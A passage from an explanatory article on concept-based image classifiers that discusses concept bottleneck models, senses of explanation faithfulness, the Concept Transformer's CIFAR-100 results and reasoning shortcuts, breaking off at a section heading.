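# Faithfulness of concept-based classifiers and whether their learned concepts are real

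## How concept-based classifiers work and what a faithful explanation would be

A concept-based classifier is a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into classes using properties that people can name, called concepts. Given a photograph of a bird, it first estimates whether the bird has a yellow belly, black wings or a cone-shaped beak, and then computes the species from those estimates. Each estimate is a concept score, a number for how strongly the concept is present in the input. An ordinary neural network computes the species from pixels through internal values that people cannot interpret, whereas a concept-based classifier's scores serve as its explanation. For example, the explanation for classifying a bird as a goldfinch might be its yellow belly. The value of that explanation depends on what the scores measure, and naming a score "yellow belly" does not guarantee that it measures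 whether the belly is yellow.

The standard design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its present form, but the idea is older. Systems from 2009 for recognising faces and animals already predicted attributes first, until end-to-end neural networks overtook them in accuracy. In the 2020 method, the developer turns an end-to-end network into a CBM by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pulls each unit towards the label for its concept. Koh and colleagues tried this on knee x-rays, with clinical signs such as bone spurs as concepts, and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 attributes as concepts. The field has grown quickly since, and *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 100 works, over 80% of them on images alone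 and nearly all on classification.

### One photograph, worked through

The concept predictor g turns the photograph x into a list of concept scores, c = g(x), and the label predictor f turns those scores into a class, y = f(c). The model is called a "bottleneck" because f receives no other information about the photograph. In most CBMs, f is linear, meaning that for each class it multiplies every score by a weight and adds up the results. The following invented example has three concepts and two species.

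| Concept | Score | Weight for goldfinch | Points | Weight for crow | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black wing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 | 2.7 |
| Yellow belly | 0.8 | 3 | 2.4 | −2 | −1.6 |
| Cone-shaped beak | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Total | | | 3.6 | | 0.8 |

The softmax, the usual rule for turning such totals into probabilities, gives goldfinch 94%. The table is also the explanation, and it shows that most of the goldfinch's points come from the yellow belly. Suppose a birdwatcher sees that the yellow is only light reflected from a leaf and sets the yellow-belly score to 0. Goldfinch falls to 1.2 points, crow rises to 2.4, and the classifier's answer changes to crow, with a probability of 77%.

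Replacing a score and recomputing the answer is called an intervention, and being able to do this was a large part of the original case for CBMs. On the knee x-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention changes a value inside the model, not the knee itself, so a concept like swelling can be useful to the model without being a cause of arthritis.

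### Three ways to train it

The training data for a CBM pair each photograph with a species label and a set of concept labels. In independent training, g learns to predict the concept labels from photographs, and f separately learns to predict the species from the true concept labels. The two parts meet only at test time. Sequential training produces g in the same way, but f then learns from the scores that g outputs, errors included. Joint training fits both parts at once by minimising a single sum,

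task loss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · concept loss(g(x), c),

where c now stands for the true concept labels and λ sets how much they count. As λ approaches zero the model becomes an ordinary network with no regard for concepts. As it grows very large, the result approaches sequential training.

Independent and sequential training correct g using only concept labels, but joint training also changes g when the model misclassifies a bird, because the optimiser pushes each concept score in the direction that would help correct the species prediction. Suppose two species both lack a yellow belly and the model confuses them. Giving one a yellow-belly score of 0.05 and the other 0.20 adds very little to the concept loss, and f can use the difference to tell them apart.

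Koh and colleagues present this freedom as an advantage because the concepts can be "refined to improve predictive performance". On the birds, independent and sequential CBMs misclassified 24.0% and 24.3% of the test photographs, the joint CBM 19.9%, and a standard network 17.5%. Average concept error was 3.1% for the joint model and 3.4% for the other two. Using the class labels to refine the concepts therefore raised task accuracy (the share of inputs with the right final class) by about four points without reducing measured concept accuracy (the share of concept predictions that agree with the labels). This may mean that joint training left the concepts intact, or that it changed them in ways concept accuracy doesn't measure.

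*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) found evidence that concept scores can carry more than the concept. It trained models to predict knee severity grades using only one concept each and compared them with an oracle, a predictor given that concept's true value. Depending on the concept, the oracle's error was 0.59 to 0.80, while the joint models' error was 0.44 to 0.50. A score that measured only the concept should not beat the concept's true value by that much, so the joint models' scores must have carried extra information about the severity grade, which researchers call leakage. Independent and sequential models stayed much closer to the oracle.

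Even with separate training, the concept labels can carry information about the class. Koh and colleagues, for example, gave all birds of a species the same concept labels. Independent training also requires true concept labels for training f as well as g, which Knab and colleagues describe as often a limitation in practice. They find that no training regime dominates and that joint and sequential training are both widely used.

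### Vectors, frozen networks and discovered concepts

A CBM with too few concepts loses accuracy, because whatever the concepts leave out cannot reach f. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, widened the bottleneck to deal with this. Their concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors for each concept from the photograph, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", and from the pair a probability p that the concept is present. It then mixes them:

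v = p · v⁺ + (1 − p) · v⁻.

The label predictor reads the mixed vectors of all the concepts, joined end to end. The explanation consists only of the probabilities. If a concept is present but has p = 0.1, a person can intervene by setting p to 1, which replaces the mixture with v⁺. Random replacements during training prepare the label predictor for these corrections.

v⁺ and v⁻ both depend on the photograph, so a CEM can assign two birds to different species even if their probabilities are identical for every concept. It would then give the same explanation for two different answers. The vectors can also hold information beyond the concepts they are named after. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports that, in a synthetic robot task, a probe (a simple classifier trained on a model's internal values) could use a CEM's vectors to identify a property missing from the concept set with 99% accuracy,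 although the CEM itself made little use of that property.

Another family of models starts with a network that is already trained and keeps it frozen. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) collect 50 pairs of pictures with and without stripes for the concept "stripes", fit a linear boundary between the network's internal values for the two groups, and keep the direction perpendicular to that boundary. The concept score of a new picture is how far its internal values extend along this direction. Alternatively, CLIP, a model that places images and text in one shared space, can turn the word "stripes" into a direction without example pictures. A sparse linear label predictor then learns to predict the classes from the scores. Class labels play no part in choosing the directions, though the frozen network may have learned from the same classes earlier. The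 term post-hoc CBM now covers the whole family.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a hybrid version, which adds a second path from the frozen network straight to the classes. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the original network reached 70.1% accuracy, the post-hoc CBM 52.0% and the hybrid 68.0%. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) describes such a path as reducing faithfulness to the bottleneck. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that the extra path changes the answer only where the concepts get it wrong. That is a fair defence of the answers the concepts get right by themselves, but it doesn't cover the sixteen points of regained accuracy, where the concepts alone give the wrong class and so cannot be the reason for the right one.

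In all these designs, somebody supplies the concept names first, and the model then learns to detect what they describe. Knab and colleagues call this order top-down. Bottom-up methods find patterns first and name them later. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the example of DiscoverThenName, which trains a sparse autoencoder (a network that rebuilds its input from a few active units out of many) on CLIP's image vectors. It treats each resulting direction as a concept and gives it the name whose vector is closest. Other methods supply no names, and *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) notes that users must then interpret the concepts themselves. The order matters for trust because a score can fail to match a name given in advance, whereas a name added later is a guess about an existing pattern, and a bad guess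 doesn't change the model's scores or answers.

### Three questions inside one word

The literature calls explanations faithful in at least three senses, and a model can satisfy one while failing another.

*Did the model use this score to reach its answer?* This question is closest to how research on explanations generally uses the term "faithfulness". *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour on a particular input. An explanation that meets this standard is faithful to the computation. A plain CBM does well here because f receives only the scores. The hybrid does worse, and so does a CEM if the explanation lists only probabilities.

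Even this sense of faithfulness is not fully settled. Shanklin and colleagues studied explanations that pick out important parts of an input, and showed that accepted tests can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. One test checks whether the selected words are enough to support the prediction, and another checks whether deleting them destroys it. They conclude that the general definition leaves real choices open. They did not examine CBMs, but the same two tests make sense for concept scores and could presumably disagree there too.

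A concept score is faithful to its name if it tracks the property it is named after. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) uses "faithful" in this sense. It defines a concept predictor as faithful if it minimises the expected gap between its scores and the true concepts over the inputs of the actual task, and it notes that work on leakage uses the word differently. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) frames the requirement in terms of communication, so the model's representation has to align with the concepts that a particular person understands.

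The goldfinch example shows how an explanation can be faithful in one of these senses but not the other. If we exchange two of the names in the table and keep every number, the unit called "cone-shaped beak" now responds to yellow bellies and the unit called "yellow belly" responds to beaks. The totals are still 3.6 and 0.8, and the answer is still goldfinch, but the explanation now credits the beak with 2.4 points. This describes the computation accurately, since that unit did contribute 2.4 points and setting it to 0 still changes the answer to crow. But it is false about the bird, because the unit was responding to the yellow belly.

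A concept score is grounded if it responds to the evidence a person would cite. A score can be grounded without being faithful to the concept's name, and faithful without being grounded. A "yellow belly" score might depend only on the belly yet react to any bright colour, or it might be right about nearly every belly while depending on the head. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) tested for dependence on the wrong body part by blacking out parts of bird photographs. Covering the part a concept describes changed its score by 0.113 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1, while covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. In one example, covering the tail left the predicted tail colour unchanged, which Raman and colleagues attributed to the model inferring the colour from the body or head.

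Inferring a concept from other parts of the image is not always a mistake, since a birdwatcher does much the same when a branch hides the tail. But if the model infers the tail colour from the rest of the bird, the explanation "it is a cardinal because the tail is red" is not based on seeing the tail, and the score will be wrong for the occasional bird whose tail doesn't match. Images with black patches are also unnatural inputs, so how close the two figures are matters more than how large they are. When Raman and colleagues instead compared ordinary pictures with the same value for a concept, models trained on varied combinations of concepts did much better. In a synthetic set of triangles and squares, training on half of the possible combinations was enough to reduce the largest average difference in score to 0.06.

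### What accuracy can and cannot tell

We cannot answer any of the three questions from task accuracy. The goldfinch model with exchanged names classifies every photograph exactly as the original does. More generally, if we scramble the concept scores with any reversible operation P and the label predictor undoes it first, the final answer is unchanged: f(P⁻¹(P(g(x)))) = f(g(x)). Training on class labels alone therefore does not favor the version in which the names fit. Task accuracy also doesn't show whether the model relied on the concepts, since the hybrid gains accuracy by bypassing them, or where in the picture the evidence lay. Schmalwasser and colleagues find that random concepts can give competitive accuracy.

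Concept accuracy is a better measure because it would immediately reveal the exchanged names, provided that somebody has labelled the test pictures. But it measures agreement on those pictures only. If two concepts have the same label in 98% of them, a predictor that uses the first concept's label for both is wrong about the second in only 2%. Raman and colleagues prove a broader version of this result, and Koh and colleagues conceded in a 2020 footnote that a skewed validation set can give high concept accuracy to a model that relies on spurious correlations. Concept accuracy is also computed from rounded scores, so 0.05 and 0.20 both count as a correct "absent", although the label predictor receives the unrounded scores. Discovered concepts usually have no labels to compare with.

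In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured these properties separately. To measure grounding, they estimated how much each pixel raised a concept's score, then calculated the share of that total that fell inside the region annotators had marked for the concept. Grounding was consistently weak across five supervised designs, including the original CBM and the CEM, even where task and concept accuracy were high. They also found that aiming for higher concept accuracy can reduce leakage, so concept accuracy is a useful measure, though a partial one.

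## Right super-class, wrong fine-grained reason: the Concept Transformer on CIFAR-100

The Concept Transformer is a concept-based classifier with a mathematical proof that its explanations are faithful to its computation. *Concept-Centric Transformers* (Hong, Park and Pavlic, 2023) tested it on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs of everyday things. It gave the right broad category for 92.1% of the photographs, but the concept it relied on most was right for only 73.3%, so many of its right answers rested mainly on a wrong concept. For example, it correctly classified a photograph of a boy as "people", but the concept it relied on most was "baby". This could mean that the model's concepts are not real, or only that boys and babies look alike in small photographs.

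### From attention to an answer

*Attention-based Interpretability with Concept Transformers* (Rigotti, Miksovic and colleagues, 2022) presents the Concept Transformer, which is designed to replace the last layer of an existing image network. It uses attention, which compares each item in one list with every item in another and turns the similarities into weights.

The image network cuts the photograph into P patches and computes a vector for each. The Concept Transformer holds one further vector for each concept. Training adjusts these concept vectors, and afterwards they stay the same for every photograph. The model compares each patch p with each concept c, and a softmax over the concepts turns the results into attention weights α_pc, which add up to 1 for each patch. The average of a concept's weights over all patches is its relevance score:

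γ_c(x) = (1/P) Σ_p α_pc.

From each concept vector the model also computes a list β_c, which contains one number per class. The probability of class i is then the i-th entry of

softmax( Σ_c β_c γ_c(x) ).

This is the same arithmetic as in the goldfinch table, with γ_c as the concept scores and β_c as the weights. The main difference is that the relevance scores add up to 1, so each one measures a share of attention. In a CBM, "black wing" and "yellow belly" can both score close to 1, but here one score can rise only if others fall. This works better for concepts that exclude one another, such as the ten digits, than for the parts of a bird. For concepts that describe the whole picture, the model uses one vector instead of many patches, so P is 1.

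### What the proof covers

Rigotti and colleagues call the relevance scores "faithful by design", and they make this precise in Proposition 1. Concept c most favours the class with the largest number in β_c. If the relevance score γ_c is set to zero and all other scores stay the same, the probability of that class must fall.

Setting γ_c to zero subtracts γ_c β_c from the class totals, and the favoured class loses the most because its entry in β_c is the largest. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between totals, so the favoured class becomes less probable.

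The proposition guarantees that the model uses the score, but not what the score measures, because the proof doesn't depend on what makes γ_c large. It holds even for an untrained model with random vectors, or when two names are swapped, as in the goldfinch example.

Even as a statement about use, the guarantee is limited, because the class that a concept favours need not be the class that the model chose. Rigotti and colleagues also state the proposition for a single attention head, but their experiments use several parallel heads, each with its own weights, and their code averages the attention over the heads to produce the explanation. A concept could favour different classes in different heads, and the average would hide this.

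### Training the attention to fit the names

To tie the concepts to their names, Rigotti and colleagues add an explanation loss to the ordinary classification loss:

L = L_cls + λ ‖A − H‖².

A contains the model's attention weights, and H contains the weights a person would want, for example all the weight on "7" for a picture of a 7. The last term adds up the squared differences between them. If λ is zero, the model learns from class labels alone.

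The Concept Transformer was first tested on MNIST Even/Odd, where the pictures are handwritten digits, the concepts are the ten digits, and the answer is "even" or "odd". With 7,000 training pictures, accuracy reached 99% both with the explanation loss (λ = 2) and without it (λ = 0). With only 100 to 500 pictures, the explanation loss, which uses concept labels, improved accuracy by around five points. With enough data, however, accuracy did not show whether the concept named "7" had anything to do with sevens, because the labels "even" and "odd" do not determine which concept stands for which digit.

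A second dataset, of photographs of everyday objects with attributes such as "wheel" and "snout", gave a similar result. As Rigotti and colleagues raised λ from 0 to 5, the concept error, which measures how far the attention is from the attribute labels, fell from 0.246 to 0.060, while task accuracy stayed between 60.1% and 61.5%.

The explanation loss matters most for mistakes that still produce the correct class. In one MNIST example, the model gave most of its attention to "9" for a picture of an 8 and answered "odd". The class label is enough to reveal this mistake because 8 is even. If the model had confused a 7 with a 9, its answer would have been right, and only the explanation loss would have penalized the mistake.

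### One hundred concepts and twenty answers

A classifier has many chances to make this second kind of mistake on CIFAR-100. The dataset contains 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 fine-grained classes, grouped into 20 super-classes of five. The super-class "people", for example, contains baby, boy, girl, man and woman. Hong and colleagues used the fine-grained classes as concepts and the super-classes as answers. They counted an explanation as right if the concept with the most attention was the photograph's true fine-grained class.

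"Concept-Centric Transformers" compares the Concept Transformer with the paper's own successor to it, the Concept-Centric Transformer. Both models were built on the same small vision transformer and trained with an explanation loss at λ = 1. In the best version of the newer model, the top concept was correct for 83.4% of the test photographs and the super-class was correct for 93.0%.

Out of 10,000 test photographs, the Concept Transformer had the right super-class for 9,210 and the right top concept for 7,330. Even if all 7,330 were among the 9,210, at least 1,880 photographs had a right answer with a wrong top concept, which is 18.8% of the test set and about a fifth of the right answers. For the newer model, the same subtraction gives at least 960 photographs, which is 9.6% of the test set and about a tenth of its right answers.

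The true numbers are higher if a model sometimes has the right fine-grained class but the wrong super-class. *Visually Consistent Hierarchical Image Classification* (2024) found that CLIP often made this mismatch when it predicted the two levels separately. But the numbers cannot exceed the share of photographs with a wrong top concept, which is 26.7% for the older model and 16.6% for the newer one. The older model's results also varied more between training runs. Its fine-grained accuracy has a 95% interval of ±2.9 points, compared with ±0.1 for the best newer version.

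### Ordinary classifiers and human annotators

Results from systems that weren't designed to explain their predictions help show whether a fifth is a lot. Hong and colleagues took several such results from *MultiplexNet* (2021), which studied ways to build the super-classes into an ordinary classifier, because it is acceptable to mistake a maple for an oak but not for a tractor.

The hierarchical model in that study predicts the super-class first and then the fine-grained class within it. DL2 instead adds a penalty to the training loss when the model breaks a logical rule. *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* (2024) gives the rule for the "people" super-class, which requires the probabilities of baby, boy, girl, man and woman to add up to either 0% or 100%. MultiplexNet builds a slightly looser version of this rule into the output layer, so the model cannot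 break it.

In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), crowd workers gave the CIFAR-100 training photographs both fine-grained and super-class labels. The fine-grained labels were wrong for 40.2% of the photographs and the super-class labels for 25.6%.

| Classifier | Fine-grained class right (%) | Super-class right (%) | Difference (points) | Difference as a share of right super-classes |
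|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept Transformer | 73.3 | 92.1 | 18.8 | 20% |
| Concept-Centric Transformer | 83.4 | 93.0 | 9.6 | 10% |
| Plain network | 75.0 | 84.0 | 9.0 | 11% |
| Hierarchical model | 71.2 | 84.7 | 13.5 | 16% |
| DL2 | 75.3 | 84.3 | 9.0 | 11% |
| MultiplexNet | 74.4 | 85.4 | 11.0 | 13% |
| Crowd workers | 59.8 | 74.4 | 14.6 | 20% |

The four networks in the middle of the table use a different backbone, the convolutional Wide ResNet 28-10, so we can't attribute the gap between them and the two transformers to the use of concepts. Still, the Concept Transformer's fine-grained accuracy is close to the plain network's. The difference between its super-class and fine-grained accuracy is twice as large mainly because its super-class accuracy is eight points higher. This difference is a poor measure of concept quality by itself, because a model could shrink it by getting more super-classes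 wrong without improving its concepts.

Logical consistency doesn't solve the problem either. MultiplexNet's predictions satisfied its logical rule on every photograph, but the fine-grained class was still wrong for about a quarter of them.

At least a fifth of the crowd workers' correct super-class labels came with a wrong fine-grained label, the same share as for the Concept Transformer. The comparison is rough, because the workers labelled training photographs and used slightly different super-classes. Some of their errors may reflect gaps in knowledge, since a person may have no clear idea what a flatfish is. But the workers surely have a real concept of a boy, and a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels may not show enough detail to identify one.

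### Fixed concept vectors and concept slots

Hong and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two transformers with two photos. The older model gave most attention to "baby" for a photo of a boy, and to "ray", another fish, for a photo of a shark. The newer model picked "boy" and "shark", and it concentrated its attention on fewer concepts. These are two chosen examples, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

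Their explanation for the improvement is that the older model has one fixed vector per concept, which may struggle to capture which features of a particular photograph matter. The Concept-Centric Transformer computes its concept vectors, called slots, anew for each photograph:

1. Each slot starts from an initial vector, and the model compares it with the feature vectors of the image.
2. A softmax across the slots makes them compete for each feature.
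3. Each slot takes a weighted average of the features, and a small recurrent network merges this average into the slot. Depending on the version, the model goes through this process once or three times.
4. The model adds a position vector to each slot to mark which concept it stands for.

The features then attend to the finished slots, much as patches attend to concepts in the older model.

Competition between slots can't explain the result on CIFAR-100, though. The concepts there describe whole pictures, so Hong and colleagues feed in a single summary vector for each photograph. A weighted average of one vector is that vector, whatever the weights, so by their equations all slots receive the same update. The improvement may instead come from the extra layers or from the slots, which still depend on the photograph. The training settings may also have contributed, since Hong and colleagues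 chose them for the plain vision transformer and then used them for both concept models.

The newer model's concepts fit their names more often, but because it uses slots, its relevance scores leave out more of the computation. In the one-head formula for the older model, β_c is the same for every photograph, so the relevance scores fully determine the answer. In the newer model, β_c depends on the slot, and therefore on the photograph. Two photographs with identical relevance scores can then end up in different super-classes, just as two birds with identical probabilities can in a CEM. Proposition 1 still applies to each photograph separately.

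### Did the older model sacrifice its concepts?

Hong and colleagues suggest that the Concept Transformer's fine-grained accuracy may be low because it is "making hallucinations to greedily achieve super-class accuracy" without forming sound concepts. This could happen if "boy" and "baby" both favour "people", because the classification loss would then barely distinguish between them and the model could attend to either.

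The explanation loss distinguishes between concepts in the same super-class. If the target puts all the weight on "boy", then putting all the attention on "baby" gives a loss of 1² + 1² = 2, while putting it all on "boy" gives a loss of 0. The model also learned far more than the super-classes. Its top concept was right for 73.3% of the photographs, compared with about 18% if it had recognised only the super-class and picked one of the five concepts at random.

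The results on object photographs with attributes also count against the suggestion. If a model had to depart from its concepts to classify correctly, then raising λ, which forces it to follow them, should have lowered accuracy, but accuracy barely fell. However, that was a different dataset, and Hong and colleagues compared the two models on CIFAR-100 at only one value of λ. Training the Concept Transformer on CIFAR-100 at several values would test the suggestion directly. If it is right, a larger λ should improve fine-grained accuracy and reduce super-class accuracy.

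Part of the 18.8 points may also come from looking only at the top concept. In an invented example, the input is a photograph of a boy. Each kind of person adds 8 times its relevance score to "people", and "chimpanzee" adds 8 times its score to its super-class, "large omnivores and herbivores". The other 18 super-classes get nothing.

| Concept | Relevance score | Points for "people" | Points for "large omnivores and herbivores" |
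|---|---|---|---|
| Baby | 0.30 | 2.40 | 0 |
| Boy | 0.28 | 2.24 | 0 |
| Girl | 0.22 | 1.76 | 0 |
| Chimpanzee | 0.20 | 0 | 1.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | 6.40 | 1.60 |

The softmax gives "people" a probability of 96%. Hong and colleagues' measure would count the explanation as wrong because "baby" scores 0.02 higher than "boy". But the evidence for "people" is sound, since 80% of the attention is on kinds of people. Setting "baby" to zero reduces the probability of "people" to 70%, and setting "boy" to zero reduces it to 74%, so the two matter almost equally. A reader who sees only "baby" gets a false explanation, but one who sees all four scores learns that the photograph probably shows a child.

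The model can even predict the right super-class when the top concept belongs to a different one. With scores of 0.30 for chimpanzee, 0.25 for baby, 0.24 for boy and 0.21 for girl, it still predicts "people" with a probability of 90%. Hong and colleagues write that the concept with the most attention determines the super-class, but the formula adds up the contributions of all concepts, so this is only reliably true if one concept dominates.

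### Telling a confused concept from an unreal one

A concept of a boy is real if its score tends to be higher for boys than for other people, even if it is wrong about many boys. An unreal concept might respond equally to all people and be called "boy" only because the training data supplied that name.

ROC-AUC, a common measure of concept quality, can fail to show this difference. It is the probability that a random picture with the concept gets a higher score than a random picture without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Out of every 100 photographs in CIFAR-100, one shows a boy, four show other people and 95 show something else. A detector that responds equally to all people would achieve an ROC-AUC of 0.98 for "boy", because it scores the boy above the 95 photographs without people and the same as the other four. On photographs of people alone, it would get 0.5. A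 useful test therefore has to compare only fine-grained classes within the same super-class. The Concept Transformer's overall accuracy suggests that most of its concepts would pass, but an average over 100 concepts can hide a few that would fail.

*Hierarchical Concept-based Interpretable Models* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) gives direct evidence that good results at the coarse level can hide poor ones at the fine level. The model is a CEM in which a concept such as "contains vegetables" has sub-concepts such as "contains onions". Hill et al. trained one version with automatically generated labels for the sub-concepts and a control with labels for the coarse concepts only. They then matched the control's sub-concepts to the names that fitted best.

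On animal photographs, both versions reached 98% task accuracy and an ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the coarse concepts. On the sub-concepts, the ROC-AUC was 0.88 with labels and 0.73 without. On synthetic pictures of kitchens, the two versions were again almost equal in task accuracy and on the coarse concepts, but the ROC-AUC on the sub-concepts was 0.88 with labels and 0.75 without. These figures cover all pictures, not only siblings, so some of the remaining success may come from detecting the coarse concept.

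Hill and colleagues also intervened on the sub-concepts. Correcting them tended to raise task accuracy in the version with sub-concept labels and could lower it in the control. The effect of a correction is a good sign of whether a concept affects the prediction as its name implies. But this test would help little with the CIFAR-100 image of the boy, because moving the attention from "baby" to "boy" should leave the answer at "people" whether or not the two concepts are real.

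Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2024), in *Abstraction Alignment*, take another approach. They add up the probabilities of sibling classes and measure how much of the model's uncertainty disappears. In the invented example above, 64% would. For an ordinary CIFAR-100 classifier with 67.7% accuracy, they found that 74% of the uncertainty on photographs of people disappeared at the level of "people". They consider such confusion harmless if the user doesn't need the finer distinction.

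Predictions whose confidence stayed within one super-class made up nearly half of that classifier's predictions but only 18% of its mistakes. By contrast, at least 70% of the Concept Transformer's wrong top concepts came with the right super-class, compared with at least 58% for its successor and about 36% of the wrong fine-grained answers for the plain network in *MultiplexNet*. The measures and backbones differ, but this is what we would expect if training on super-class labels discourages mistakes across super-classes but not within them. It supports a weaker version of Hong and colleagues' suggestion, in which the super-class labels influence which concept mistakes occur without making the concepts unreal.

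But uncertainty that disappears at the super-class level doesn't prove that the finer concepts are real. A model that divided its probability at random among the five kinds of people would also have no uncertainty left at "people". The result also depends on the choice of super-classes. Boggust and colleagues show a photograph for which the classifier divided its probability among shark, whale and dolphin. These animals look alike, but CIFAR-100 groups sharks with fish and the other two with aquatic mammals. Confusing a shark with a whale therefore counts as a larger mistake than confusing it with a ray.

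Changing the super-classes could turn this weakness into a test of whether the concepts depend on the grouping. *Fine-grained Classes and How to Find Them* (2024) sorted the CIFAR-100 classes into a second set of super-classes and found that methods for recovering the fine-grained classes worked about equally well with either set. One could retrain the Concept Transformer on the second set and see which animals its "shark" concept confuses with sharks. The concept would not depend on the grouping if it still picked out sharks and confused them with the same animals as before. If it instead confused them with the other classes in their new super-class, the super-class labels would be shaping the concept.

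### Recent models that check both levels

Papers on several recent classifiers report agreement between levels directly. In *Hierarchical, Interpretable, Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Model*, Xie, Cai and colleagues (2026) train one set of concepts to predict broad categories and another to predict fine-grained classes. The fine-grained classes here are final predictions rather than concepts, but the measurements are more informative than those on CIFAR-100.

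On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the fine-grained answer was right for 75.5% of the pictures and at least in the right broad category for 87.8%. Every right fine-grained answer is also in the right category, so the difference, 12.2 points, is the exact share of pictures given a wrong class within the right category. On bird photographs, the share was 9.0 points.

Xie and colleagues also measured how often the two answers agreed. A training term that rewards agreement raised the rate from 80.8% to 84.4% on ImageNet, but the share of fine-grained answers in the right category rose by only 1.6 points. On the bird dataset, agreement rose by 2.1 points and the share in the right category by 0.4. Much of the extra agreement therefore didn't make the fine-grained answers more accurate at the category level.

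When the coarse and fine-grained answers disagree, the fine-grained one may be more reliable. In Xie and colleagues' model, the classifier for broad categories was right on 81.5% of the ImageNet pictures, and the category implied by the fine-grained answer was right more often. *Cross-Hierarchical Bidirectional Consistency Learning for Fine-Grained Visual Classification* (2025) treats neither level as the reference and measures consistency in both directions.

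*Hyperbolic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) applies the idea to the concepts themselves. If the concept "school" is active, its parent "building" should be active too. For a standard model on a set of scene photographs, this consistency fell to 0.08 under the strictest limit on how many concepts could be active, and the new design more than doubled it. A low score doesn't necessarily mean that "school" is unreal, because such a limit can exclude a parent concept for lack of room. A wrong concept can also pass this check, as the photograph of the boy would with "baby" and "people" both active.

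## Right answers from wrong digits: reasoning shortcuts

The Concept Transformer had a concept label for every training photograph in CIFAR-100. Many concept-based classifiers have few or no concept labels and learn their concepts mainly from the class labels. Such a model can classify every input correctly and still get every concept wrong, because the class labels often fit many different sets of concepts equally well.

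### Counting the readings that fit

Suppose that, in the Even/Odd task from the previous section, a model separates the ten digits perfectly but may mix up their names. Its answers are still right as long as it gives even digits the names of even digits and odd digits the names of odd ones. There are 5! = 120 ways to assign the five even names and 120 ways to assign the five odd ones, so 120 × 120 = 14,400 namings give the right answer every time, but only one of them names every digit correctly.

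The model can fit the labels without telling all ten digits apart. For example, it could classify every even digit as 4 and every odd digit as 7. If different digits can share a value, each of the ten has five possible values with the right parity, so 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 assignments fit the labels.

CIFAR-100 has 20 super-classes of five classes each, so by the same count there are (5!)²⁰, or about 3.8 × 10⁴¹, ways to name the classes that keep every super-class correct. If classes can share names, there are 5¹⁰⁰, or about 7.9 × 10⁶⁹.

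These numbers don't measure how likely training is to end in a wrong reading. They also apply only if the model has just class labels, so they don't explain why the Concept Transformer, which also had concept labels, confused boys with babies.

### Two sums and six readings

A more informative label can also fail to determine the concepts. Suppose a model applies the same concept predictor separately to two handwritten digits and adds the results by ordinary arithmetic. Its training data contain many pictures but only two kinds of pair: 2 and 3, labelled 5, and 2 and 4, labelled 6. Let a, b and c be the numbers it predicts for pictures of 2, 3 and 4. The labels give only two equations for these three unknowns, a + b = 5 and a + c = 6, and any whole number a from 0 to 5 gives a solution.

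| Reads 2 as | Reads 3 as | Reads 4 as | Answer for 2 + 3 | Answer for 2 + 4 | Answer for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| **2** | **3** | **4** | **5** | **6** | **7** |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 1 |

In the second row, the model reads 2 as 1, 3 as 4 and 4 as 5. It gets both training sums right, even though it misreads every digit. The mistake shows only on a new pair such as 3 and 4, where the model answers 9. More pictures of the two old pairs wouldn't help, but adding 3 + 4 = 7 to the training data would rule out every row except the correct one.

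Such a solution is a reasoning shortcut. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define it with a map α from the true concepts to the ones the model reports, so that here α(2) = 1, α(3) = 4 and α(4) = 5. Write c for a combination of true concepts, f for the model's label predictor and f* for the correct rule. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if three conditions hold:

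- α(c) differs from c for at least one combination c;
- f(α(c)) = f*(c) for every combination c in the training data;
- the concept predictor is able to learn α.

If we look only at the three digits that occur in training, the sum task has five shortcuts, one for each wrong row of the table.

In other tasks, shortcuts remain even when the training data contain every combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must stop if it detects a pedestrian or a red light. A model that mistakes every pedestrian for a red light still stops whenever it should, but its explanation is false when there is a pedestrian and no red light. The mistake becomes dangerous if somebody reuses the concept predictor in an ambulance that may cross red lights in an emergency, because the ambulance would then not stop for pedestrians.

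### When the model also learns the rule

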